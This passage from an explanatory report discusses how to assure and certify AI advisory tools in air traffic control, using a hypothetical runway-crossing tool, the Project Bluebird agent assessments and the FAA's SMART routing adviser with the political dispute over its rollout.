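The limit also depends on why the advice is wrong. If the tool has miscounted the convoy, the red entrance lights still respond to the approaching jet. If the surveillance system has lost track of the jet, lights that use the same data will stay dark, and *b* could be close to 1. The limit for such errors is then one in 100 million.

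### Requirements and the evidence for them

The designers turn the limit into requirements for the software, the data and the people, and decide how to check each one. A few examples:

| Part | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Advise "cross" only if the last vehicle will clear the runway at least 10 seconds before the aircraft reaches the threshold | Tests with margins just above and just below 10 seconds |
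| Software | Withdraw the advice if any position it uses is more than 2 seconds old | Tests that deliberately delay or cut off the data |
| Data | Show every vehicle near the crossing | Test drives with transmitters on and off, by day, at night and in rain |
| Data | Use the right number of vehicles | Comparison of fire station records with video of convoys |
| Controllers | Reject at least half of wrong "cross" advice | Simulator sessions with planted errors |
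| Drivers | Stop at red lights even with a clearance | Driver training records and unannounced exercises |

The requirement for controllers is the hardest to check, because measuring a probability accurately takes many people. Suppose 16 controllers each receive one planted error and four accept it. The observed rate is 25 percent, but with so few people the true rate could be as high as 48 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This result would just support the assumed value of 50 percent, but would fall far short of supporting 5 percent.

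A safety case also rests on assumptions, and somebody should be responsible for monitoring each one. At LaGuardia, the assumption that the surveillance system tracks every vehicle at the hold-short line would have looked reasonable until seven vehicles arrived together. If tower staff compare the fire station's vehicle count with the display whenever a convoy goes out, they can discover that the assumption is false without an accident.

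The amount of evidence should depend on how much people rely on the tool. EASA says that AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the output. A controller who checks the crossing tool against the display that supplied its data is not verifying it independently.

### Software assurance levels

The European standards body EUROCAE publishes the main software standard for air traffic systems on the ground as ED-109A, and its American counterpart RTCA publishes it as DO-278A. It has six assurance levels, from AL1, the strictest, to AL6, which requires almost nothing. The more harm a software failure could contribute to, the stricter the level.

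Developers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At AL3, the tests must run every statement. At AL2, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false, and at AL1 they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

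For the rule "hold if an aircraft is close or the data are old", a test with a close aircraft and fresh data runs the instruction to hold. A second test, with a distant aircraft and fresh data, covers the other outcome, in which the rule does not trigger a hold. AL1 requires a third test, with a distant aircraft and old data, to show that old data alone will trigger a hold.

A tool that could contribute directly to a fatal collision would normally belong at AL1. The manufacturer could argue for a less strict level because the controller and the red lights could prevent wrong advice from causing a collision. But people tend to rely on advice that is usually right, so a regulator should be wary of giving much weight to the controller as a safeguard.

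An assurance level describes how carefully people built and checked the software, and it can't be converted into a failure rate. Software developed to AL1 might still give wrong advice more than once in 10 million crossings, for example because the code correctly implements a mistaken requirement. The safety case needs other evidence for the failure rate.

### Why learned software is harder to assure

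The tool might use a neural network, trained on past landings, to predict when each aircraft will reach the crossing point. The network's code is mostly multiplications and additions, so a single test may run every line of it. The developer could report complete code coverage after one landing, but that would prove almost nothing. The network's behaviour depends on perhaps a million numbers learned in training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement.

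*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes machine learning functions as inferred from data, whereas conventional software is coded from requirements. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) covers both airborne and ground systems and outlines what a new standard would need to contain.

EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a system trained on a sample of data will perform adequately on data it was not trained on.

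An average error rate can hide failures in rare conditions. Suppose the test data contain a million crossings by trucks travelling alone and 40 by seven-vehicle convoys. If the tool gets every lone truck right and every convoy wrong, its error rate is 0.004 percent. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which conditions matter, such as rain, darkness and convoys, and report results for each one separately. The developer also has to test robustness separately. If changing a truck's speed by a tenth of a metre per second turns "hold" into "cross" in a case that should be far from borderline, something is wrong with the network.

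The developer could also avoid learned software for the decisions that matter most. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, argue that agents trained by trial and error are hard to verify and explain. Their design, Mallard, follows rules written with controllers' help. Before it accepts a plan, it simulates up to an hour of traffic with different winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact. If the plan creates a new conflict, Mallard changes it and simulates the whole airspace again. Mallard is designed for high-altitude traffic on fixed routes, and so far its developers have only walked through it with controllers and run initial tests in simplified scenarios.

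A crossing tool could combine the two approaches. A learned model would predict arrival times, and a short conventional program would block "cross" whenever an aircraft was within, say, 60 seconds of the threshold. The developer could test that program thoroughly by ordinary methods, and most of the safety case would depend on it. However, the program would block some safe crossings, and it couldn't respond to an aircraft missing from its data.

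### What is in force and what is still a draft

A manufacturer with conventional software has settled rules to follow, but most of the rules for learned software are unfinished:

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| ED-109A/DO-278A, on ground software | In use |
| EU regulations 2023/1768 and 2023/1769, on air traffic equipment | In force |
| EASA's AI concept paper, Issue 2 | Published guidance |
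| EASA's AI concept paper, Issue 3 | Draft |
| EASA's AI specifications (NPA 2025-07) | Draft |
| ED-324/ARP6983, on machine learning | Draft |
| The FAA's AI assurance roadmap | Published plan, not a rule |

The two EU regulations set out how air traffic equipment is approved. EASA certifies the most critical equipment, while for other types an approved manufacturer can declare that its design complies. A crossing tool would probably need a certificate because its purpose is to prevent collisions. The details are still changing, as EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) presented draft guidance on both regulations, and EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* lists a December 2025 proposal to update the technical specifications.

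A certificate covers only the equipment, so the air traffic service must also show that the tool is safe with its own runways, sensors and staff. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes plans to revise and simplify the rules for these assessments by 2028. It also includes plans for rules by the same year to support better alerts about collisions on runways and taxiways, partly because controllers sometimes give clearances without realising that a runway is occupied.

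EASA classifies AI systems by the relationship between the system and its user. Level 0 covers information processing with no link to a decision. At level 1, AI assists a person, as the crossing tool would. At level 2, it acts automatically under human oversight, and at level 3, it works with little or no human intervention. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, gives guidance for levels 1 and 2 and sets fewer objectives for lower-risk uses. The draft of Issue 3 adds level 3 and more AI techniques, including learning by trial and error. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August.

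The concept papers are guidance, while NPA 2025-07 is the start of formal specifications. EASA wrote these specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) describes them as the first of two steps, the second being to adapt the rules for each area of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. EASA plans to adopt the general specifications in 2027 and to finish the rules for areas such as aerodromes in 2028.

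ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to do for machine learning roughly what ED-109A does for conventional software. EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE International have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but by late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027, along with an analysis of the standard's gaps for systems that learn by trial and error.

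The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relies on industry standards where possible. How to certify learned software with confidence is still an open problem in the United States too, according to *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026).

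The FAA regulates aviation and also runs most American control towers, so it would often be judging a system that its own controllers use. A separate FAA office oversees its air traffic services, but publishing the test results would let outsiders check the agency's reasoning. The dispute over the testing of SMART, the FAA's AI routing adviser, has made outside checks a practical concern.

### From recorded data to daily use

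While the rules are unfinished, manufacturers and air traffic services can test a tool in an order that reveals most faults before anyone's safety depends on it.

Developers can start by testing the system on recorded data. An airport with 100 crossings a day produces 36,500 examples a year, which developers can replay repeatedly, with delays or missing tracks added. The final test should use data from months that were not used to develop the system. It also needs an independent record of where the vehicles were, such as video, because a truck that the radar lost is also missing from the surveillance recording. Recordings contain few close calls, since controllers seldom let a truck cross in a tight gap.

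Simulation with controllers can supply the close calls. Researchers can recreate the LaGuardia convoy, block a radio call or have the tool give wrong advice, then measure how long controllers take to respond. This is the first stage that tests the controller and the tool together. Its main weakness is that controllers in a simulator expect trouble.

Shadow mode then tests the tool on live traffic. Analysts compare its advice with what the controllers did:

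| | Controller let the vehicle cross | Controller held the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Tool advised "cross" | Check the actual margin | Find out what the controller knew |
| Tool advised "hold" | Check whether the tool was too cautious or the controller took a risk | Check a sample |

In 90 days, an airport with 100 crossing requests a day would produce 9,000 comparisons between the tool's advice and the controller's decision. If the two differed 2 percent of the time, analysts would have 180 cases to study. The most important are those in which the tool advised "cross" and the controller held the vehicle. Because the vehicle didn't cross, the analysts have to calculate whether it would have got across in time. They should also ask the controller about the decision the same day, before he or she forgets the reason.

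Shadow mode, which the developers of the runway status lights also used, is a good test of sensors and predictions in real weather. But if controllers can't see the advice, the trial can't show whether they would rely on it too much.

The tower can then begin limited use, perhaps at one crossing point, in daylight, for single vehicles with transmitters. An extra controller could watch the runway without looking at the tool. The tower should write down in advance what would stop the trial, such as one wrong "cross" or three unexplained losses of data in a week, because people who have spent years and a lot of money on a tool can easily find reasons to discount a failure. If the trial goes well, the tower can add darkness, convoys and busier traffic one at a time, so that any new problem is easier to trace.

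Monitoring continues for as long as the tool is in use. EASA wants organisations to be able to detect falling performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour. A tower could record the difference between the predicted and actual time at which each vehicle clears the runway, which would reveal problems sooner than waiting for near misses. If the average error grows from 1 second to 3, the margins are shrinking, and staff can find out why while nobody is in danger.

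### How much can trials without a failure prove?

Suppose the tool has handled *n* crossings without a single wrong "cross". Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the crossings are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence. For large *n*, the answer is close to

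*p* = 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the crossing tool, it gives these limits:

| Crossings without a failure | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 9,000 (90 days in shadow mode at one airport) | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3.65 million (a year at 100 airports) | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

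Only the last row, with 30 million crossings and no failures, meets the requirement. One airport would take more than 800 years to record that many crossings, and 100 airports would take about eight. If a single failure occurred in that time, they would need about 47 million crossings.

The rule also holds only if the trials resemble future use. If one crossing in 10,000 involves a convoy without transmitters, 30 million crossings include only 3,000 such convoys. Even if the tool never failed in the trials, it could still be wrong for one such convoy in 1,000.

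A computer could simulate 30 million crossings fairly quickly, but the result would apply only to the simulated world. If the simulator always gives trucks accurate positions, none of those crossings tests what happens when two radar echoes merge.

Dividing the requirement between two safeguards is more practical. Suppose the prediction is badly wrong at most once in 10,000 crossings, and the conventional program fails to block the resulting advice in at most one in 1,000 of those cases. If the two failures are independent, wrong advice reaches the controller at most once in 10 million crossings. The developer could support the first figure with 30,000 crossings in which no prediction was badly wrong, and the second with 3,000 planted errors if the program blocked them all.

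This makes the testing feasible, but the conclusion then depends on the two failures being independent, which is much harder to test. A missing jet would make both safeguards fail at once. Engineers have to study the design to look for shared causes like this, and the tests can only confirm or contradict what they find.

### Testing software as a trainee controller

Counting failures does not show whether the decisions that turned out well were good ones. In Project Bluebird, a British research project, NATS instructors judged the quality of decisions directly when they graded two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon. Carvell and colleagues took the assessment from the basic course at NATS, where trainees spend five months in the classroom and on about 30 simulator exercises.

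The agents' developers could use versions of the 30 practice exercises freely, but not the three final ones. In each half-hour final exercise, an instructor watched the agent direct traffic and graded it on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", for safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then read the reports on all three exercises and decided whether each skill was satisfactory. An agent passed only if all four were.

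Neither agent passed:

| Agent and date | Skills judged satisfactory | Skills judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, improved after its developers acted on the instructors' comments, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in good time. Falcon, the optimising agent, used techniques less familiar to the instructors.

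The safety grades are the most interesting result, because the assessor commented that aircraft always stayed far enough apart under both agents, but the instructors had a stricter standard. They teach trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing further. Hawk failed to do this six times and gave one unsafe clearance. On a runway, a controller would meet the standard by holding a truck until the jet has passed, but not by letting it cross in a tight gap and planning to send the jet around if the truck is slow, because the radio might be blocked. Both decisions would count as successes if the only measure were collisions or near misses.

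The researchers also checked whether instructors agree with one another. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. That is far better than chance, but one strict or lenient instructor could still affect a grade, so it is sensible that an assessor reviews all the reports. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people.

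The simulator was also fairly accurate. When the researchers replayed trainees' instructions in it, at least 92 percent of the aircraft in each exercise stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their original paths. They checked the rest by hand to make sure the errors hadn't created or removed a conflict.

The assessment left out radio communication, aircraft without working transponders (the closest equivalent to LaGuardia's fire trucks), and the human factors grade, which covers things like a trainee's attitude and response to mistakes. Neither agent uses machine learning, so the results can't show how well the method works for learned software.

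### Is a human examination good evidence for software?

An examination works for people partly because the examiner can leave untested the basic abilities that nearly everyone has. A trainee who handles three difficult exercises well can almost certainly also recognise a fire truck, hear that a driver is confused and ask for help when something makes no sense. Software could pass the same three exercises and then fail because a vehicle's call sign was one character too long.

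The basic course is also only the start of a controller's training. Trainees who pass take more advanced courses and then handle real traffic under supervision before they can work alone. Software that passed the same examination would be at the same early stage.

A software fault can also reach more towers than a controller's bad habit, which affects one position in one tower. If 100 towers use the same software, they all have the same fault, and an unusual weather pattern could expose it at several of them on the same evening.

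Three exercises are also a very small sample. An agent that had no loss of separation in any of them could still lose separation in as many as 63 percent of similar exercises, at 95 percent confidence. This figure comes from the full formula because the rule of three is too rough for such small numbers. The same arithmetic applies to a human trainee, but the examiner has five months of other evidence about the trainee.

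Unlike a human candidate, software can take thousands of examinations. Instructors couldn't grade them all, so Carvell and colleagues plan to develop numerical measures and check them against the instructors' judgement. This could greatly increase the amount of evidence, although developers may end up improving the software's scores instead of its control of traffic. Reserving some exercises for human grading would help reveal this problem.

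Each new attempt also needs new exercises. If Hawk was tested on the same three exercises in August as in January, it may have improved partly because its developers knew where it had gone wrong.

On balance, failing a human examination is a good reason to reject software, but passing one is weak evidence for approving it. Both agents' safety grades revealed a weakness that a count of incidents would have missed. If the agents had passed, that would have been a reason to continue to harder tests. Tower instructors could write a similar examination for a crossing tool that included blocked radio calls, vehicles without transmitters and a convoy that changes its leader.

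### When an update reopens the safety case

Gaube and colleagues point out that overseeing an AI system includes retraining or redesigning it when its records show a problem. Each correction creates a new version, but much of the evidence in the safety case is about the old one.

Engineers can often trace a change in conventional software. If they raise the minimum margin from 10 seconds to 12, they can find every requirement and test that uses the number and repeat those tests. But retraining a neural network may slightly change all of its million numbers. A version that handles convoys better could become worse at predicting landings in a strong headwind, and engineers couldn't discover this by reading the code.

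The developer can look for such effects by running both versions on the same recordings. If they give the same advice in 99.9 percent of a million crossings, experts would have 1,000 differences to review, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. The tower can then run the new version in shadow mode while the old one stays in service and, after switching, keep the old one ready in case the tower has to go back to it.

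Evidence about how controllers use the system needs the same care. If the new version is right more often, controllers may check it less, and the old measurement of how often they accept wrong advice may no longer hold. Changing how the screen looks can have a similar effect, even if the advice is identical.

Frequent updates also limit the evidence available for each version. With a new version every year, 100 airports would complete only 3.65 million crossings with each one, enough to support a failure rate of one in 1.2 million but not one in 10 million. A tool that kept learning in service would be even harder to assess, because its behaviour could change between shifts. A tower should therefore use a fixed version and change it only for a good reason.

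The safety case can also go out of date even if the software doesn't change. If the fire service buys heavier trucks that take 5 seconds longer to reach the runway, half of the tool's 10-second margin disappears. New sensors, a new taxiway or a smaller night shift could matter just as much. The tower needs a list of changes that require a new assessment, and the fire service and the airport's construction planners need to know what is on it.

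Security fixes can't always wait for months of testing. If a flaw lets an outsider alter vehicle positions, leaving it open may be more dangerous than installing a fix that hasn't been fully tested. The tower could install the fix immediately and switch off the "cross" advice until the tests are complete. Controllers would then judge crossings themselves for a few weeks, which would also give them practice.

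## What has the FAA's AI routing adviser shown so far?

The FAA took its AI routing adviser, SMART, nationwide on 10 November 2026, 50 days into a planned 90-day evaluation. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is a planning tool for traffic managers, who try to match the number of flights to what airports and airspace can handle. It doesn't keep aircraft apart or control runways.

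### How SMART finds a better route

The software comes from Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that had already built a similar tool for dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. In June 2026 the company won a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million for SMART and a larger platform that will replace the FAA's ageing traffic flow software, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

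SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts where too many flights will need the same airspace, then suggests other routes or departure times. In *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, Davis describes SMART as predictive AI that uses machine learning, not generative AI of the kind that writes text.

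As an invented example, suppose 32 flights plan to cross a stretch of airspace between 5 and 6 p.m., and a thunderstorm will cut its capacity to 25. Traffic managers could hold seven flights on the ground for 30 minutes each. If SMART instead finds a route around the storm that takes 12 minutes longer, each of the seven arrives 18 minutes sooner than if it had been held. The detour also adds seven flights to the neighbouring airspace, so the software has to check that there is room for them.

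The FAA wants to do this planning hours, days and even weeks ahead. It intended to start with airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to FLYING's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*.

### Who can refuse a suggestion

A suggested detour passes through several hands before an aircraft flies it:

| Who receives it | What they do | Can they refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
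| FAA specialists in Washington | Review SMART's output, day and night | Yes, by not forwarding it |
| The FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia | Sends suggestions on to local facilities | Yes, by not forwarding it |
| The local air traffic facility | Decides whether the suggestion suits its traffic | Yes |
| The airline | Considers the new route for its flight | Yes |
| The controller handling the flight | Keeps it apart from other aircraft | Not clear |

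The last row is unclear because accounts differ. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that local controllers can choose to accept suggestions, while AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* says the facility's management decides. Lawmakers have asked the FAA whether controllers can override a suggestion after their managers have accepted it, but the agency does not appear to have answered publicly. Controllers keep their authority over separation, so they can still turn an aircraft away from others nearby.

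SMART is a human-in-the-loop design because its suggestions can take effect only if people pass them on. Its reviewers have much more time than a tower controller with a truck waiting at the runway.

Review by four people may be a weaker check than it seems. If each reviewer independently caught half the bad suggestions, only one in 16 would get through. But if all four relied on the same wrong storm forecast, most suggestions based on it could. The airline's dispatcher may be the most useful check, because dispatchers have their own weather reports and know how much fuel the flight will carry.

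FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that airlines were testing SMART to find better routes for the flight plans they submit, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. In this slightly different use, the airline makes the first decision instead of the last.

### From Washington to the whole country

The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "We slow roll this" and suggested that passengers might not notice a change by Christmas, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The FAA added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, and in November it extended SMART to all 22 regional centres that handle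 aircraft between airports.

Counted from the launch, the original 90-day evaluation period would end on 20 December, so it was still under way in early December. Bedford told the subcommittee that the FAA was still validating SMART and had expanded it because airlines and others wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region.

That is a reasonable motive, since analysts can learn little about a flight from Tampa to Dallas from a trial confined to Washington. But the expansion made SMART harder to evaluate. While only some regions had it, analysts could have compared delays with and without it in similar weather. Now they mostly have to compare this winter with earlier ones, and a mild winter could make SMART look better than it is.

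### The reported benefits

All the published figures come from the FAA or from Delta Air Lines:

| Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| 180 flights rerouted by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each | FAA |
| More than 200 flights rerouted, with similar average savings | Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer |
| 42 minutes saved on a flight from Tampa to Dallas | FAA |
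| An hour saved on one flight in the Atlanta area | Rebecca Guy |
| 29 Delta flights in Atlanta accepted new routes on 4 November | Delta |
| Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of 58 suggestions | Delta |

Scripps News reported the Tampa flight, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported the figures from Guy and Delta. The FAA and Delta both have an interest in the tool's success. The FAA chose it, and Delta's chief executive says the airline is "actively engaged in the development process", according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*.

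The total savings so far are small. Over 50 days, 180 rerouted flights saved 10 minutes and 80 gallons of fuel each, or 30 hours and 14,400 gallons altogether. That is fewer than four flights a day, a low number but normal for a limited trial. It is far too early to weigh the savings against the price of a 12-year contract that also covers another platform.

The flights were also unevenly spread across days. Delta's 29 flights on a single day equal about a sixth of the FAA's total of 180, so the average may depend heavily on a few days of bad weather. A few large savings could raise the average too. If ten of the 180 flights had saved 42 minutes each, the other 170 would have saved only about 8 minutes on average.

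The biggest uncertainty is what the FAA compared these flights with. In the thunderstorm example, the detour saves 18 minutes compared with waiting on the ground, but takes 12 minutes longer than the original route would in clear weather. If the storm moved away early, the flights might have arrived sooner by waiting a few minutes and taking the original route. The FAA does not appear to have published its method or said whether the savings were predicted or measured. It also hasn't reported whether rerouted flights delayed others in the airspace they moved into.

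Bedford told the subcommittee about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture indicated, forcing 19 flights to Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this by running SMART on the data available before the storm to see what it would have suggested.

### What 50 out of 58 can't show

Atlanta-area facilities accepted 86 percent of the suggestions they received, which suggests that local managers found most of them usable. The acceptance rate doesn't measure safety, because a facility can accept a bad suggestion or refuse a good one. To assess safety, analysts would need to know what happened afterwards, such as whether a new route took aircraft into turbulence or gave a controller too many flights at once.

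The acceptance rate doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the suggestions either. Suppose 50 of the 58 suggestions were good and eight were bad. A careful manager would accept only the good ones. A careless manager who refused eight at random would, on average, accept about 43 good suggestions and seven bad ones. Both would have an acceptance rate of 86 percent.

The 58 suggestions include only those that reached the facilities. If the specialists and the command centre had already discarded another 58, people would have accepted only 43 percent of what SMART produced. Time pressure can also raise the acceptance rate, as it may have done in the Irish experiment described earlier.

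The eight refusals could be more informative than the 50 acceptances. SMART may be using poor staffing data if managers refused suggestions because they were short of staff that afternoon, or poor forecasts if they refused because the storm was somewhere else. In October, lawmakers asked the FAA how it records and evaluates accepted and overridden suggestions.

### What the critics want to know

Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called on the FAA to suspend SMART the day it launched. Graham (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer helped lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers asking for a pause.

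The lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Several sources had told them that frontline workers got only a few days' notice of the launch, or none. The lawmakers also worried that overworked staff would rely too much on the software's advice.

The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had completed and signed the safety risk assessment used in its own safety management system, and whether it had skipped or shortened any reviews to meet the launch date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage, and what results would count as success after 90 days. They cited a White House memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact" and asked whether SMART falls into this category. High-impact systems need testing before use, an impact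 assessment with independent review, and sufficient training for operators.

On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to audit SMART and the larger platform. They feared that the AI might "hallucinate safety-critical information". The word usually refers to generative AI inventing facts, so it probably doesn't fit SMART, but a wrong forecast from a predictive model could still send flights towards a storm.

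The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and could not yet say how the tool would affect controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. This is an objection to how the FAA introduced SMART, not a finding that it is unsafe. Jim Starnes, a Delta dispatcher who speaks for the airline dispatchers' union, also said of SMART's impact, "we don't know yet".

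After the nationwide expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. They requested the data behind the decision and asked what backups would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART failed. They also mentioned reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

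### How the FAA and the developer reply

The FAA's main answer is that people make every decision. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the agency as saying at launch that SMART "cannot be used to replace the critical role air traffic controllers play". Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" in response to the October letter. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, told NPR, "The machine never makes a decision", according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. He thinks much of the scepticism comes from people who haven't seen the software.

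These replies are a good answer to the fear that AI is directing aircraft. SMART is separate from the systems that controllers use to keep aircraft apart, which is also the reason officials give for saying it played no part in the ground stop of 13 November. But the replies don't answer the questions about testing and training. Reviewers need the authority to refuse a bad suggestion and enough information to recognise one. Nobody outside the FAA can judge whether they have that information without seeing how the agency trained them.

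Davis reports that officials also say they tested SMART, trained employees and carried out assessments before expanding it beyond the Washington region. That could be true even though the lawmakers have seen no results. Publishing the assessments would settle much of the dispute. At the hearing on 1 December, Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford what benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford said the FAA had placed a safety officer in the project and kept it separate from controllers' systems, but he named no specific benchmarks.

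Whether a signed safety assessment exists is a factual question, regardless of which party asks it. Party politics may intensify the dispute, since Democrats wrote the critical letters and the administration is Republican.

As of early December 2026, the FAA does not appear to have published a safety assessment of SMART, and the GAO does not appear to have published an audit of it. The lawmakers set no deadline for the GAO. Nobody appears to have publicly linked an accident or a near miss to the tool, but this is only mildly reassuring because 200 flights are a small sample. Even if SMART had caused no safety problem on any of them, by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as one in 67 flights.

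### Does any of this apply to runways?

SMART's results, like experience with older flow tools, are very weak evidence for a tool that advises when a fire truck may cross a runway. SMART's data include runway closures, but it doesn't need to track whether a truck has passed the hold-short line. A crossing tool has to avoid rare and catastrophic mistakes, whereas SMART's published benefits are measured in minutes and gallons.

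Towers can learn more from how the FAA introduced SMART. If the FAA tries a crossing tool at a few airports, it should keep similar airports without the tool for comparison until the evaluation ends. It should also involve controllers in the design, because they know about local problems that developers could miss, such as a taxiway where drivers often take the wrong turn.

SMART could also make it harder for vehicles to cross runways. The FAA expects it to create capacity, and if that fills more of the landing slots at a busy airport, there will be fewer long gaps between arrivals. In the earlier example, a seven-vehicle convoy could not cross when arrivals were 60 seconds apart. An evaluation that counts only delays and fuel would miss this effect, so the FAA should also track how long vehicles wait at runways and how often controllers have to send arrivals around.
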